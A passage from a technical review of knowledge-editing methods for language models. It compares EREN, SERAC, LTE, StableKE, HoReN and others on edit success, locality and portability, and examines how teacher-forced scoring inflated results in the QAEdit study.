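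EREN's base model was FLAN-T5-XL, a version of T5-XL further trained on many tasks written as instructions. The question-answering edits came from CounterFact, to which Chen and colleagues added questions about the edited subject that were unrelated to the edit. The fact-checking edits came from FEVER, a dataset of statements that a model must judge true or false.

In hand-checked samples, Chen and colleagues found wrong labels in 36.9% of the out-of-scope CounterFact questions and 42.7% of the FEVER examples. For example, a question about what language Danielle Darrieux speaks was labelled as unrelated to an edit to her mother tongue. An automatic filter left no errors in the CounterFact sample but an error rate of 26.5% in FEVER, so they also cleaned a set of 128 FEVER edits by hand. The filter was a language model that judged whether an edit bears on a question. EREN relies on the same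 kind of judgement, so the filtering may have slightly favoured it.

Edit success here includes rephrased questions, and the answer has to match exactly.

| Method | CounterFact: success | CounterFact: locality | FEVER: success | FEVER: locality | Clean FEVER: success | Clean FEVER: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0% | 100% | 41.9% | 100% | 38.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 17.0% | 0.4% | 58.9% | 49.8% | 58.8% | 13.0% |
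| Fine-tuning, one matrix | 1.9% | 9.2% | 58.9% | 49.7% | 57.7% | 60.8% |
| SERAC | 96.9% | 51.4% | 60.1% | 67.9% | 60.4% | 97.6% |
| EREN | 96.9% | 96.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 93.8% | 96.7% |

### How fine-tuning collapsed

Both baselines fine-tuned the model directly on each edit, stopping once it gave the new answer or after 50 steps. After all 1,024 CounterFact edits, the model with all its weights trained gave the requested answer to only 17.0% of in-scope questions and had kept 0.4% of its other answers. Most edits had presumably worked at first, before later ones undid them. Chen and colleagues report that after enough sequential updates the model produced unintelligible text.

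The step sizes make this less surprising. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.00001, one edit moves a weight by about 0.0005 at most, but 1,024 edits could move it by as much as 0.5. The study had no baseline that limited how far the weights could move from their original values, so its results are not evidence against projected fine-tuning with one shared limit.

The FEVER scores probably overstate how well the fine-tuned models did. The two versions have identical edit success and almost identical locality. Such different training methods would be very unlikely to match that closely unless both models gave one answer to nearly every question, which still gets about half of true-or-false questions right. Chen and colleagues combine success $S$ and locality $L$ in a harmonic mean, $2SL/(S+L)$. On the full FEVER set, this is 54.0 for fine-tuning all the weights and 59.1 for the unedited model,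 so by this measure the edits made the model worse.

### How EREN reads its notes

EREN stores each edit as a note, which is a plain sentence such as "The prime minister of the UK is Andy Burnham". When a question arrives, a ready-made retrieval model called Contriever turns it into a vector and picks the five notes whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's vector. The base model then receives these notes and the question, with an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the notes don't contain the answer. If it replies "unanswerable", it gets the question again without the notes and answers as it would have before the edits.

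EREN requires no training or access to the weights, so it also works on models available only through an API. Chen and colleagues ran it on GPT-3.5. However, an unrelated question takes two runs of the large model.

EREN's high locality comes mostly from the option to decline. When the model had to answer in a single step, edit success on CounterFact was 98.4%, but locality was only 24.5%. Adding the second step raised locality to 96.8% and lowered edit success by 1.5 points. EREN also depends on a base model that follows instructions. With the original T5, the combined score was about half as high, mainly because irrelevant notes changed the model's answers. In 2022, Mitchell and colleagues also got poor results when they put retrieved edits in the prompt of T5-large, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

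As the number of edits rose from one to 1,024, EREN's combined score fell by less than 4%.

### A question that needs two edits

The prime minister's constituency was a bad test of portability with only one edit, but a second edit makes the question fair. Suppose the memory holds these two notes among a thousand others:

- The prime minister of the UK is Andy Burnham.
- Andy Burnham is the member of Parliament for Makerfield.

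Someone asks, "Which constituency does the UK's prime minister represent?" The unedited model would answer with Keir Starmer's seat, Holborn and St Pancras.

SERAC passes on only the highest-scoring edit, probably the first, since it shares "prime minister" and "UK" with the question. The counterfactual model then has the prime minister's name but must supply his constituency from its training data, which can't have included the answer. If SERAC passes on the second edit instead, the counterfactual model lacks the fact that Burnham is prime minister, though it may still copy "Makerfield" from the edit and be right by luck.

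If both notes are among the five EREN retrieves, it puts them before the question, and the base model can then link the office to Burnham and Burnham to Makerfield. Retrieval is the weak point, because the second note doesn't mention the prime minister and Contriever ranks it only by comparing it with the question. In a memory full of notes about politicians, five others could easily rank higher.

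Chen and colleagues point out that two edits together may imply an answer that neither implies alone, so the scope of several edits can be larger than the union of their separate scopes. To test this, they took 512 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions draw on more than one passage, and stored all the passages as edits. As EREN retrieved more notes, edit success rose from 23.4% to 70.7%, while locality fell from 100% to 89.1%. They did not run SERAC on these questions.

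### Why SERAC fell behind

SERAC matched EREN's edit success on CounterFact but changed nearly half of the out-of-scope answers. The breakdown of locality by type of question shows where this happened:

| Editor | Questions about similar subjects | Other questions about the edited subject |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 89.3% | 33.1% |
| SERAC with harder training examples | 89.4% | 63.4% |
| EREN | 97.0% | 95.9% |

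Yao and colleagues had found almost the opposite, with SERAC preserving 99.50% of the edited subject's other attributes on GPT-J. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues trained SERAC only on zsRE, to test it on datasets it had never seen. zsRE's unrelated questions are random and rarely share a subject with the edit, so a classifier can do well on them by checking only the subject's name. Adding similar but unrelated questions to the training data nearly doubled SERAC's score on the edited subject's other attributes.

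The counterfactual model also performed poorly outside its training data. Chen and colleagues turned 512 CounterFact edits into questions beginning "Is it true that", and SERAC got every one wrong, while EREN got them all right. When asked whether it is true that Boris Johnson is the UK's prime minister, SERAC answered "Boris Johnson". SERAC did well on true-or-false questions in 2022, when its training included them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual model is too small and has overfitted to its training examples.

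A false match also harms SERAC's answers more than EREN's. EREN's base model can ignore a note that doesn't apply, but SERAC sends the question to a small model that has much less knowledge than the base model and is trained to use whatever edit it receives. SERAC also passes on only the top-ranked edit, so it can't use the right edit if that one ranks second.

Most of these problems would appear with a single edit in memory, but the chance of matching a question to the wrong edit grows with the memory. The questions about similar subjects are the best available measure of that chance. SERAC changed 10.7% of those answers with 1,024 edits, compared with 1.1% in the single-edit test by Yao and colleagues on GPT-J. The two versions of SERAC were trained differently, so the larger memory may account for only part of the difference. If each stored edit were an independent chance of a false match,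 SERAC's 2022 error rate would imply that 60% of the answers change. The measured 10.7% is far lower, which suggests that the errors cluster on certain questions.

### Training the large model to use retrieved edits

EREN gets a model to ignore irrelevant edits by letting it decline to use them, while *Learning to Edit* trains the model to ignore them. Its method, LTE, fine-tunes the base model once on 60,000 examples, some of which include one or two irrelevant edits beside the relevant one. This took about nine hours on four A100 graphics processors. After training, making an edit only requires adding it to a memory, from which LTE retrieves the three closest edits for each question.

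On single edits to the chat version of Llama 2, the training raised average edit success from 75.04% with the prompt alone to 99.94%, and locality from 48.19% to 80.62%. It lowered the model's PIQA score from 65.0% to 61.3%, though the average over six general benchmarks barely changed.

LTE lost little edit success over a long sequence, but questions that require using the edited fact became harder:

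| Sequential edits | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.00% | 86.16% | 82.64% |
| 100 | 99.90% | 80.66% | 80.38% |
| 1,000 | 99.64% | 76.59% | 78.67% |

In the batch test on the chatbot task, between one edit and 1,000, SERAC lost about 13 points, one-layer fine-tuning dropped to zero, MEMIT fell from 44.75% to 29.33%, and LTE fell from 85.29% to 79.66%. In sequential tests on factual datasets, ROME and MEMIT maintained their performance up to about 100 edits but had declined sharply by 500. SERAC scored clearly below LTE in those tests, but *Learning to Edit* reports no collapse for SERAC and still treats it as the best of the earlier methods.

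### A thousand edits with StableKE

Wei, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, got a very different result for SERAC. They made 1,000 edits to Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama, and tested it on the edited questions, rephrased versions, and other facts about the old and new answers. For example, after an edit that replaces Liz Truss with Rishi Sunak as prime minister, the model should still answer correctly when asked where each of them was born.

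| Method | Edited questions | Rephrased questions | About the old answer | About the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 8.50% | 8.80% | 4.75% | 5.75% |
| SERAC | 8.40% | 3.20% | 0.79% | 0.18% |
| MEMIT | 41.40% | 44.00% | 24.91% | 18.98% |
| StableKE | 89.40% | 83.80% | 87.03% | 83.81% |

Wei and colleagues say that SERAC's parameters degraded at this scale, but that can't be true of the base model, whose weights SERAC never changes. With the edit in its prompt, unedited Vicuna answered 69.76% of the questions about old answers and 54.22% of those about new ones. If SERAC had sent even 5% of these questions to the base model, it should have scored about 3%. So either the classifier accepted almost everything, or something else in the setup went wrong.

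The other studies suggest that a faulty setup is the more likely explanation. In the EREN study, SERAC's edit success was 96.9% after 1,024 edits, and Rizwan and colleagues found similar figures after 2,000. *ELDER* (2024), which tested 1,000 sequential edits, found that SERAC had good reliability but weak generalization, while the FT-L baseline forgot earlier edits. *UniEdit* (2025) ranks SERAC among the editors most robust to long sequences of edits and attributes this to SERAC's training on example edits. The software alone doesn't explain the difference, because Wei and colleagues and *Learning to Edit* both used the EasyEdit toolkit. SERAC's performance seems to depend more on how well its classifier and counterfactual model have learned their tasks than on whether its memory holds 100 edits or 1,000.

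StableKE, which did so well here, is direct fine-tuning with more training data. For each edit, ChatGPT wrote five rewordings of the new answer and five descriptions each of the subjects of the old and new answers, such as Truss and Sunak. In a separate test on the seven-billion-weight Vicuna, edit success rose from 10.20% with one rewording per edit to 80.50% with five. If the number of passes stays the same, more rewordings also mean more training on each fact, so the gain may not come only from the variety.

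StableKE's high scores in the last two columns are weak evidence that it preserves facts outside its training data. The training descriptions were based on Wikidata entries for the same people and places that the questions in those columns cover, so the model had probably been trained on many of the answers.

General capability held up better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, Vicuna scored 44.48% before editing, 42.49% after StableKE and 41.44% after plain fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning had failed at over 90% of the edits, which the MMLU score alone would not show.

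StableKE did worse when the edits came one at a time. After 128 such edits, its edit success was 73.44% and its MMLU score was 34.72%. The extra data still helped with very few edits. When Wei and colleagues changed 16 facts in GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, edit success was 31.25% with plain fine-tuning and 100% with StableKE.

### From a thousand edits to 50,000

Later editors with an external memory have held many more edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) introduced an editor designed to overwrite as little as possible of what it has already stored. After 15,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, it scored 0.87 on edit success, 0.78 on generalization and 0.98 on locality. In the same test, WISE had fallen to 0.43 on edit success and 0.41 on generalization.

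HoReN, the 2026 editor that reached 50,000 edits, represents each edit with a key computed from the model's internal states. It averages the states at one layer over roughly the last 60% of the question's tokens, then scales the result to length one. Each key is paired with a trained vector that makes the model give the new answer when added to that layer's output.

An incoming question gets a vector $q$ in the same way. HoReN then moves $q$ a short distance towards a weighted average of the keys, $\bar k$, in which the closest keys count most:

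$$q' = \frac{0.9\,q + 0.1\,\bar k}{\|0.9\,q + 0.1\,\bar k\|}$$

HoReN applies the edit whose key best matches $q'$ if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which is 0.85 for Llama 3.1. Otherwise the unchanged base model answers. Suppose a rephrased question has a similarity of 0.84 to the right key and no other key is close. The average is then almost exactly that key, and the similarity rises to 0.87, which is enough. An unrelated question with a similarity of 0.60 to its nearest key would reach only 0.66.

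In a test with 1,000 edits, scaling the vectors raised generalization from 0.07 to 0.33, and adding the move towards the keys raised it to 0.93. The second gain is surprisingly large, because in the simple case above the move helps only questions that start between about 0.82 and 0.85. Many rephrasings must therefore have been just below the threshold, and a slightly lower one might have caught a good share of them.

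Fang and colleagues compared HoReN with other editors after 10,000 sequential zsRE edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. AlphaEdit and UltraEdit both change the model's weights. AlphaEdit first projects each update onto directions meant to leave a sample of other facts unchanged.

| Editor | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
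| AlphaEdit | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| UltraEdit | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| HoReN | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

AlphaEdit had still scored 0.97, 0.92 and 0.74 at 1,000 edits, so a test that stopped there would not have shown its collapse. At 50,000 edits, HoReN's edit success was above 0.99 and its generalization above 0.91, while locality had fallen to 0.89. These scores give partial credit for each correct token, so high scores are easier to get than under EREN's exact-match scoring. There was no fine-tuning baseline.

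Like SERAC, HoReN has trouble with questions close to an edit. On WikiBigEdit, a dataset whose unrelated questions share subjects and relations with the edits, its locality was 0.68 after 500 edits and 0.63 after 3,000. Most of the loss had occurred by 500 edits, so the similarity of the questions evidently mattered more than the size of the memory. HoReN applies only one stored edit to each question, and Fang and colleagues leave reasoning across several edits to future work. HoReN would probably fail on the Makerfield question unless the base model could already name Burnham's new seat.

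## Testing the wider consequences of edits: UniEdit, 2025

Most of the tests so far use the edited question, a rephrased version and some unrelated questions. The 2023 tests also included questions about things that follow from an edit, and fine-tuning and SERAC failed almost every question that needed one further step. *UniEdit*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, presents a much larger test of this kind, with 311,142 entries from 25 subject areas.

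### Building an entry from Wikidata

Facts in Wikidata, a database that anyone can edit, have the form (subject, relation, object), such as (UK, head of government, Andy Burnham). *UniEdit* started with 113.7 million Wikidata entities and removed those that had no English label or had an unpromising description, which left 29.9 million. It also cut the number of relations from 12,300 to about 2,400, dropping those that point to images, identifiers or web addresses.

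UniEdit then drew 30,000 subjects from each area. To keep the selection varied, it lowered the odds of drawing a subject whose description resembled those already in the sample. For each subject, it picked one fact at random as the edit. These facts are true and mostly obscure, so an edit usually teaches the model something new. Replacing an answer the model has already learned well, such as the name of a former prime minister given as the current one, is probably harder.

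Each entry contains an edit and two test questions. The generality question depends on the edited fact. It may reword the fact, use another name, reverse the relation or follow a chain of up to four facts, so "generality" here combines generalization and portability. The locality question may share a subject, relation or object with the edit, but its answer should not change. The language model DeepSeek-V3 turned the facts into sentences.

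### From a nebula to Cygnus

One edit places the planetary nebula Jo 1 in the constellation Cepheus. To build a question that follows from it, the sampling program starts with this fact and picks one end of it at random, here Cepheus. It looks up another fact involving Cepheus and adds it, unless the new fact leads back to something already in the chain. In this case it found that Cepheus shares a border with Cygnus:

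$$\text{Jo 1} \xrightarrow{\ \text{constellation}\ } \text{Cepheus} \xrightarrow{\ \text{shares a border with}\ } \text{Cygnus}$$

The program then chooses which entity will be the answer. With Cygnus as the answer, the model has to complete "The constellation of Jo 1 shares a border with". With Jo 1 as the answer, the question would have to refer to "the constellation that borders Cygnus". Several constellations border Cygnus, so the program would cut the chain there. But it doesn't apply this check to the last step. Cepheus also borders Cassiopeia, and a model that gave that correct answer could still be marked wrong.

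The locality question in this entry is about the area of Cepheus, which is 589 square degrees. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL completed the prompt with "a large, flat plain". GRACE passed because it left this wrong answer unchanged, while fine-tuning and SERAC both changed it.

Neither fine-tuning nor SERAC named Cygnus. The fine-tuned model wrote "VENUS" and SERAC wrote "Cepheiksandr", which suggests that SERAC's classifier found the edit but its counterfactual model did not reason beyond it. When a base model doesn't know a linking fact, *UniEdit* temporarily adds that fact as another edit, as it did here. But SERAC passes only one edit per question to its counterfactual model, which would also hurt it on the Makerfield question. Only IKE, which puts edits in the prompt, answered "Cygnus".

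### Results on three models

The fine-tuning baseline trained one middle layer for 25 steps, with no limit on how much its weights could change. SERAC used a sentence-embedding model as its classifier and OPT-125M, with 125 million weights, as its counterfactual model. Both of SERAC's models were trained on edits from UniEdit, an advantage that fine-tuning did not have. The study did not test projected fine-tuning.

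| Model | Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 29.69% | 28.04% | 100% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100% | 49.46% | 89.72% |
| GPT-2 XL | SERAC | 99.46% | 78.79% | 88.06% |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 35.34% | 33.04% | 100% |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100% | 57.25% | 91.26% |
| GPT-J | SERAC | 99.16% | 81.32% | 86.59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unedited | 43.68% | 51.81% | 100% |
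| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | 100% | 69.00% | 93.54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SERAC | 98.96% | 83.66% | 84.25% |

SERAC's lead over fine-tuning in generality shrinks from 29 points on GPT-2 XL to 15 on Llama 3.1. Llama already scored 51.81% before editing, and fine-tuning added only 17 points, fewer than on either of the other models, so the smaller lead doesn't mean fine-tuning works better on Llama.

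SERAC's locality is lower than fine-tuning's on all three models, by two points on GPT-2 XL and nine on Llama. Its classifier doesn't depend on the base model, so it should mistake roughly the same questions for edited ones on all three. The larger gap on Llama probably means the small counterfactual model's answers agree less often with Llama's than with GPT-2 XL's. If the three scores count equally, SERAC beats fine-tuning by only 1.5 points on Llama. Someone who cares mainly about preserving other answers might reasonably choose fine-tuning for a single edit.

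UniEdit's scoring is lenient for most generality and locality questions, where an answer counts as correct if each of its tokens is among the model's five most probable at that position. An old answer can therefore drop from first place to fifth without lowering the score. This may largely explain why fine-tuning kept 91.26% locality on GPT-J, when the 2023 study measured 37.24% on zsRE after training the same layer.

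Another feature of the test may favour SERAC. Some generality questions are about whether two descriptions refer to the same thing, such as whether two books had the same editor, and the instructions to DeepSeek-V3 specify that the answer should always be "Yes". SERAC's counterfactual model could learn this pattern from its training examples and answer correctly without using the edit, whereas fine-tuning on one fact doesn't teach the pattern. Adding questions whose answer is "No" would show how much of SERAC's lead comes from this.

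Generality usually fell when a question combined several difficulties, such as a reversed relation and an unfamiliar name, but locality did not, and it sometimes rose with longer chains. *UniEdit* suggests that longer questions overlap less with the edit, so related questions are harder to recognise and the answers to unrelated ones are less likely to change.

### Why GRACE is stable but generalizes so little

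In its sequential test, *UniEdit* applied edits one after another to the same three models. Performance generally declined as edits accumulated, most severely with ROME. Fine-tuning declined less than ROME, and AlphaEdit, which projects its updates, was much steadier than ROME. SERAC and GRACE held up best. The paper presents these results as curves without a table of scores, so the ranking is more useful than any estimate of the gaps between methods.

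GRACE's scores hardly changed even after many edits. This is less impressive than it sounds, because GRACE responds to little besides the exact wording of an edit and so rarely disturbs anything, however many edits it stores. It matches questions to edits by the distance between the model's own internal states, and nothing has trained the model to put a question about Jo 1's neighbouring constellation close to the statement that Jo 1 is in Cepheus. On the three models, GRACE's generality was 28.00%, 33.16% and 51.89%, within about a tenth of a point of the unedited scores.

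SERAC's trained classifier detects many more of these questions but also makes more false matches, so its locality was 12 to 16 points below GRACE's.

*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports the same pattern after 2,000 sequential edits on CounterFact and zsRE, where GRACE has the best locality of the baselines but generalizes poorly. The paper also describes SERAC as unsuitable for sequential editing because of catastrophic forgetting. That claim is hard to reconcile with SERAC's design, which keeps every edit in a list, and with the other tests of SERAC at a thousand edits or more. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that retrieval-based methods remain robust under both single and sequential editing.

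SERAC can still fail to find or use an edit that it has stored. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives its scores on the chat version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, first for single edits and then for sequential ones:

| Dataset | Edit success | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 97.0 → 94.9 | 60.0 → 44.9 | 61.3 → 40.6 |
| Recent Wikidata facts | 99.0 → 92.0 | 36.4 → 33.6 | 64.9 → 47.0 |
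| Counterfactual Wikidata facts | 99.0 → 78.0 | 32.4 → 29.3 | 76.7 → 42.7 |

Portability fell by 18 to 34 points, far more than edit success did. The 2023 portability tests could not have detected this drop because they mostly used a single edit. It probably happens because a question requiring inference may share few words with the right edit, so another stored edit can score higher. On the counterfactual facts, SERAC also lost 21 points on the edited questions themselves, so its stability depends on the data.

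### Training SERAC on one subject area

*UniEdit* also trained separate versions of SERAC on five subject areas and tested them on GPT-2 XL. Each version did best in its own area and fairly well in related ones. For example, training on chemistry helped with biology, and training on data science helped with computer science. Their generality was considerably lower than that of the version trained on the full range of subjects.

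Some of that fall may come from having less training data. An average subject area has about 12,400 of the 311,142 entries, and the researchers attribute the fall to both the scale and the breadth of the training data. Training on an equally small sample drawn from all 25 areas would separate the two effects.

Reliability also depended on which area SERAC was trained on. This suggests a problem with the counterfactual model, because the classifier should have little trouble matching an edit to its own wording. Even with the full training set, the small counterfactual model sometimes garbled unfamiliar names. When asked the edited question about Jo 1, SERAC wrote "Gepheikscape" instead of "Cepheus".

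Anyone applying SERAC to a new kind of fact, such as newly approved drugs, should therefore test it first on edits of that kind and on questions whose answers follow from those edits. A locality test alone probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because locality barely varied with the training area. The researchers attribute this to the locality questions usually containing little specialist content.

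Other editors that use retrieval may be able to avoid this dependence. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* describes LightEdit, an editor whose component for selecting relevant edits was trained only on zsRE, CounterFact and a third dataset. LightEdit averaged 91.65 over UniEdit's three scores without training on UniEdit. SERAC averaged about 89 in the original study after training on UniEdit, though the two experiments may differ in other ways.

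### Sequences that mix different kinds of edit

A model in use may need changes to more than its facts. In *MuEdit*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) edited Llama 3 on five tasks in a row without resetting it, using 500 examples each of English facts, Chinese-language knowledge, safety behaviour, reading comprehension and sentiment labels. AlphaEdit's edit success on the English facts fell from 98.9% immediately after those edits to 30.1% after all five tasks. A better task order raised the final figure to 55.1%.

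Liang and colleagues explain the loss through the weight changes that AlphaEdit allows, which are those that leave a sample of other outputs unchanged. Each task has its own sample, and few changes may be safe for two samples at once. If $N_i$ is the space of changes allowed for task $i$, they measure the conflict between two tasks as

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\dim(N_i \cap N_j)}{\min\{\dim N_i,\ \dim N_j\}}$$

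If one task allows 100 independent directions of change, another allows 80, and they share 60, the conflict is $1 - 60/80 = 0.25$. Their editor orders tasks to keep conflict between neighbours low, and loosens the protection where conflict remains high. Its final edit success on the English facts was 88.5%.

Fine-tuning and SERAC are both baselines, but their scores are not reliable enough to compare. According to the appendix, the SERAC experiments on GPT-2 XL worked on the feed-forward weights of the last three blocks, but SERAC doesn't edit weights, and the description would suit MEND better. The main results are for Llama 3, for which the paper gives no SERAC settings, and Liang and colleagues had not released their code. The fine-tuning scores are also doubtful because seven of the nine in the main table match MEMIT's to four decimal places.

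The order of the tasks should not affect a correctly implemented SERAC, but its two networks would need training examples for all five kinds of edit.

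## Scoring answers that the model writes freely: QAEdit, 2025

Many published editing scores come from tests that give the edited model the correct answer along with the question, and check how well it predicts each word from the correct words before it. The model never writes an answer by itself. This procedure, called teacher forcing, began as a way to train models, and *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes it as widely adopted for scoring edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, ACL, July 2025) measured how much teacher forcing and related scoring practices had inflated the field's results.

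### A wrong answer that scores two thirds

Let $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_n$ be the tokens of the right answer to a question $x$. A model that writes freely bases each prediction on what it has already written:

$$\hat y_j = \arg\max_v\ p(v \mid x, \hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_{j-1})$$

Under teacher forcing, it bases each prediction on the correct earlier tokens:

$$\hat y_j = \arg\max_v\ p(v \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{j-1})$$

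*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester joins the question and the right answer into one input and reads off a prediction at every position. This takes only one run of the model. The usual score is the match ratio, the share of positions where $\hat y_j = y^*_j$.

For example, the answer to "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Suppose each word is one token and the edited model predicts "Albert" as the first token.

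| Text before the prediction | Prediction | Right word |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Albert | Wilhelm |
| The question, Wilhelm | Conrad | Conrad |
| The question, Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Röntgen |

Two of the three predictions match, so the score is 2/3. If the model wrote freely, it would start with "Albert", probably continue with "Einstein", and get the question wrong. It can score 2/3 even without the edit, since any model trained on text about the discovery of X-rays can finish "Wilhelm Conrad".

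Teacher forcing also reveals the length of the right answer. The tester checks exactly $n$ positions, so anything the model would write after "Röntgen" doesn't count. Yang and colleagues print one answer that keeps repeating Röntgen's full name. Another, to a question about when April Fools' Day ends at noon, reads "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Both count as correct if the scorer truncates them to the length of the right answer.

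Teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct words as it predicts, can inflate partial credit but can't give a wrong answer a perfect score. If every prediction is right under teacher forcing, a model that always picks its top choice will write the same answer on its own, because each correct prediction leaves it with the same text to continue from. Truncation, however, can give a wrong answer a perfect score, because the model may write nonsense after the part that is scored.

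### QAEdit and the four differences in scoring

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three ordinary question-answering datasets: 11,313 from TriviaQA, 4,326 from SimpleQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions, which collects real Google searches. GPT-4 identified each question's subject, which ROME and MEMIT need, and wrote a rephrased version of the question. QAEdit measures locality with random unrelated questions from zsRE so, like zsRE, it is a weak test of damage to nearby facts.

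They edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. For the chat version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, this left 12,715 questions. The edits therefore correct real mistakes, unlike CounterFact's.

For scoring, they proposed WILD ("without intervention, live decoding"), which follows the usual practice in question answering. It differs from the usual scoring of edits in four ways:

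| | Usual scoring of edits | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question alone | An instruction such as "Please answer the question", then the question |
| Earlier words of the answer | The correct ones | The model's own |
| End of the answer | The length of the right answer | Where the model stops, for example at a full stop or line break |
| Score | Share of matching tokens | Right or wrong, mainly as judged by a second language model |

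### Single edits

The study tested six editors: FT-M (one-layer fine-tuning with the loss over the whole new answer), MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE. It did not test SERAC or include a separate baseline for projected fine-tuning. The scores below are for edit success on QAEdit, with the model reset after each edit.

| Editor | Llama 2, usual scoring | Llama 2, WILD | Mistral 7B, WILD | Llama 3 8B, WILD |
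|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.562 | 0.560 |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 | 0.555 | 0.691 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 | 0.563 | 0.649 |
| MEND | 0.942 | 0.333 | 0.544 | – |
| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 | 0.024 | 0.121 |
| GRACE | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

On Llama 2, the average drops from 96.8% to 38.5%. In their abstract, Yang and colleagues attribute the higher figure to earlier work, but it equals the average they got themselves with the usual scoring. This makes the comparison stronger, because the model, questions and editors are the same in both cases.

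Harder questions explain little of the drop, because edit success also fell substantially on zsRE and CounterFact. Averaged over all three models, it fell from 0.956 to 0.389 on QAEdit, from 0.956 to 0.438 on zsRE, and from 0.965 to 0.557 on CounterFact.

On rephrased questions, FT-M scored 0.560 with Llama 2 and 0.576 with Llama 3, about the same as on the edited questions. The wording of the question therefore accounts for few of the points FT-M lost.

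The paper describes the side effects of single edits as minor. That holds for most of the editors, but not for FT-M, which scored highest under the usual method and did the most damage on Llama 3. Under WILD, Llama 3 kept only 61.0% of its answers to unrelated questions on QAEdit and 13.8% on CounterFact after FT-M edits, compared with 92.0% and 84.5% after ROME edits.

### Changing the scoring one step at a time

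To find out which differences mattered, Yang and colleagues ran controlled tests on Llama 3 with 3,000 random QAEdit questions, changing one part of the scoring while holding the others fixed. Their results can be put in a chain, in which each column keeps the changes made in the columns before it:

| Editor | Usual scoring | Instruction added | Model writes freely | Judge replaces token matches | Model decides when to stop |
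|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.800 | 0.751 | 0.528 |
| ROME | 0.985 | 0.930 | 0.851 | 0.783 | 0.556 |
| MEMIT | 0.965 | 0.907 | 0.786 | 0.704 | 0.529 |
| WISE | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.592 | 0.482 | 0.108 |
| GRACE | 0.998 | 0.412 | 0.036 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

FT-M's largest drop, 22 points, comes from letting the model decide when to stop. Without the instruction, this drop is far larger, from 1.000 to 0.202. When the model is given only the question, writing freely doesn't lower FT-M's score, as expected from its perfect score under teacher forcing. The model had therefore learned the answers but not where to end them. This is probably because FT-M's training loss covers only the words of the new answer, so training doesn't directly affect what the model writes after them.

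The instruction makes a model edited with FT-M less likely to begin with the right answer, but more likely to stop after giving it. The second effect is larger, so FT-M's score under free stopping rises from 0.202 to 0.528 with the instruction.

WISE also loses the most from free stopping, falling from 0.482 to 0.108. Yang and colleagues attribute the sharp falls of both WISE and GRACE to the edited models adding false information after a correct answer. Their results suggest a different cause for GRACE. Once the prompt includes the instruction, GRACE gets only 0.3% of answers right even at the correct length, so it has almost no correct answers to spoil. The few extra words before the question evidently keep GRACE from matching it to the stored edit.

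GRACE's results also provide a rough baseline. With the instruction added, it scored 0.412 under teacher forcing, although it answered almost nothing correctly when writing freely. Most of that score must come from the unedited model's ability to continue an answer when given its beginning. A teacher-forced score of 50% or 60% may therefore mean that an editor changed very little. Wang and colleagues' score of 56.94% for fine-tuning Llama 2 with a limit is in this range. Yang and colleagues found teacher-forced scoring in three codebases, including EasyEdit, Wang and colleagues' toolkit.

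### Whether the new scoring is too strict

The judge is instructed to mark a repeated correct answer as wrong. A model that writes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times gets no credit, though a reader would still learn who won the prize. Part of FT-M's drop therefore comes from the form of its answers, which a developer might be able to fix by training the model to end them. The share of facts that FT-M taught the model is probably closer to 0.751, its score at the correct length, than to 0.528.

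*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* argues that judge models are biased on very short answers, and the answers in most editing datasets have fewer than five tokens. Exact matching avoids the judge but rejects synonyms and answers formatted differently. In the controlled tests, however, switching from token matches to the judge lowered FT-M's score by only five points and ROME's by seven, so bias in the judge is unlikely to account for most of the fall.

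Before QAEdit, *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) objected that the standard measures use only the next few tokens after a short prompt, and it scored paragraph-length text instead. Some later studies also had models write freely. *EtCon* (2025) follows Yang and colleagues' design and adds an instruction to reason step by step before answering, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free writing as a core measure.

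### A thousand edits in sequence

For the sequential test, Yang and colleagues chose 1,000 QAEdit questions that all three unedited models had answered wrongly, and edited them one by one without resetting the model. WILD gave these scores at the end:

| Editor | Llama 2: success | Llama 2: locality | Mistral: success | Mistral: locality | Llama 3: success | Llama 3: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
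| FT-M | 0.531 | 0.072 | 0.454 | 0.204 | 0.229 | 0.004 |
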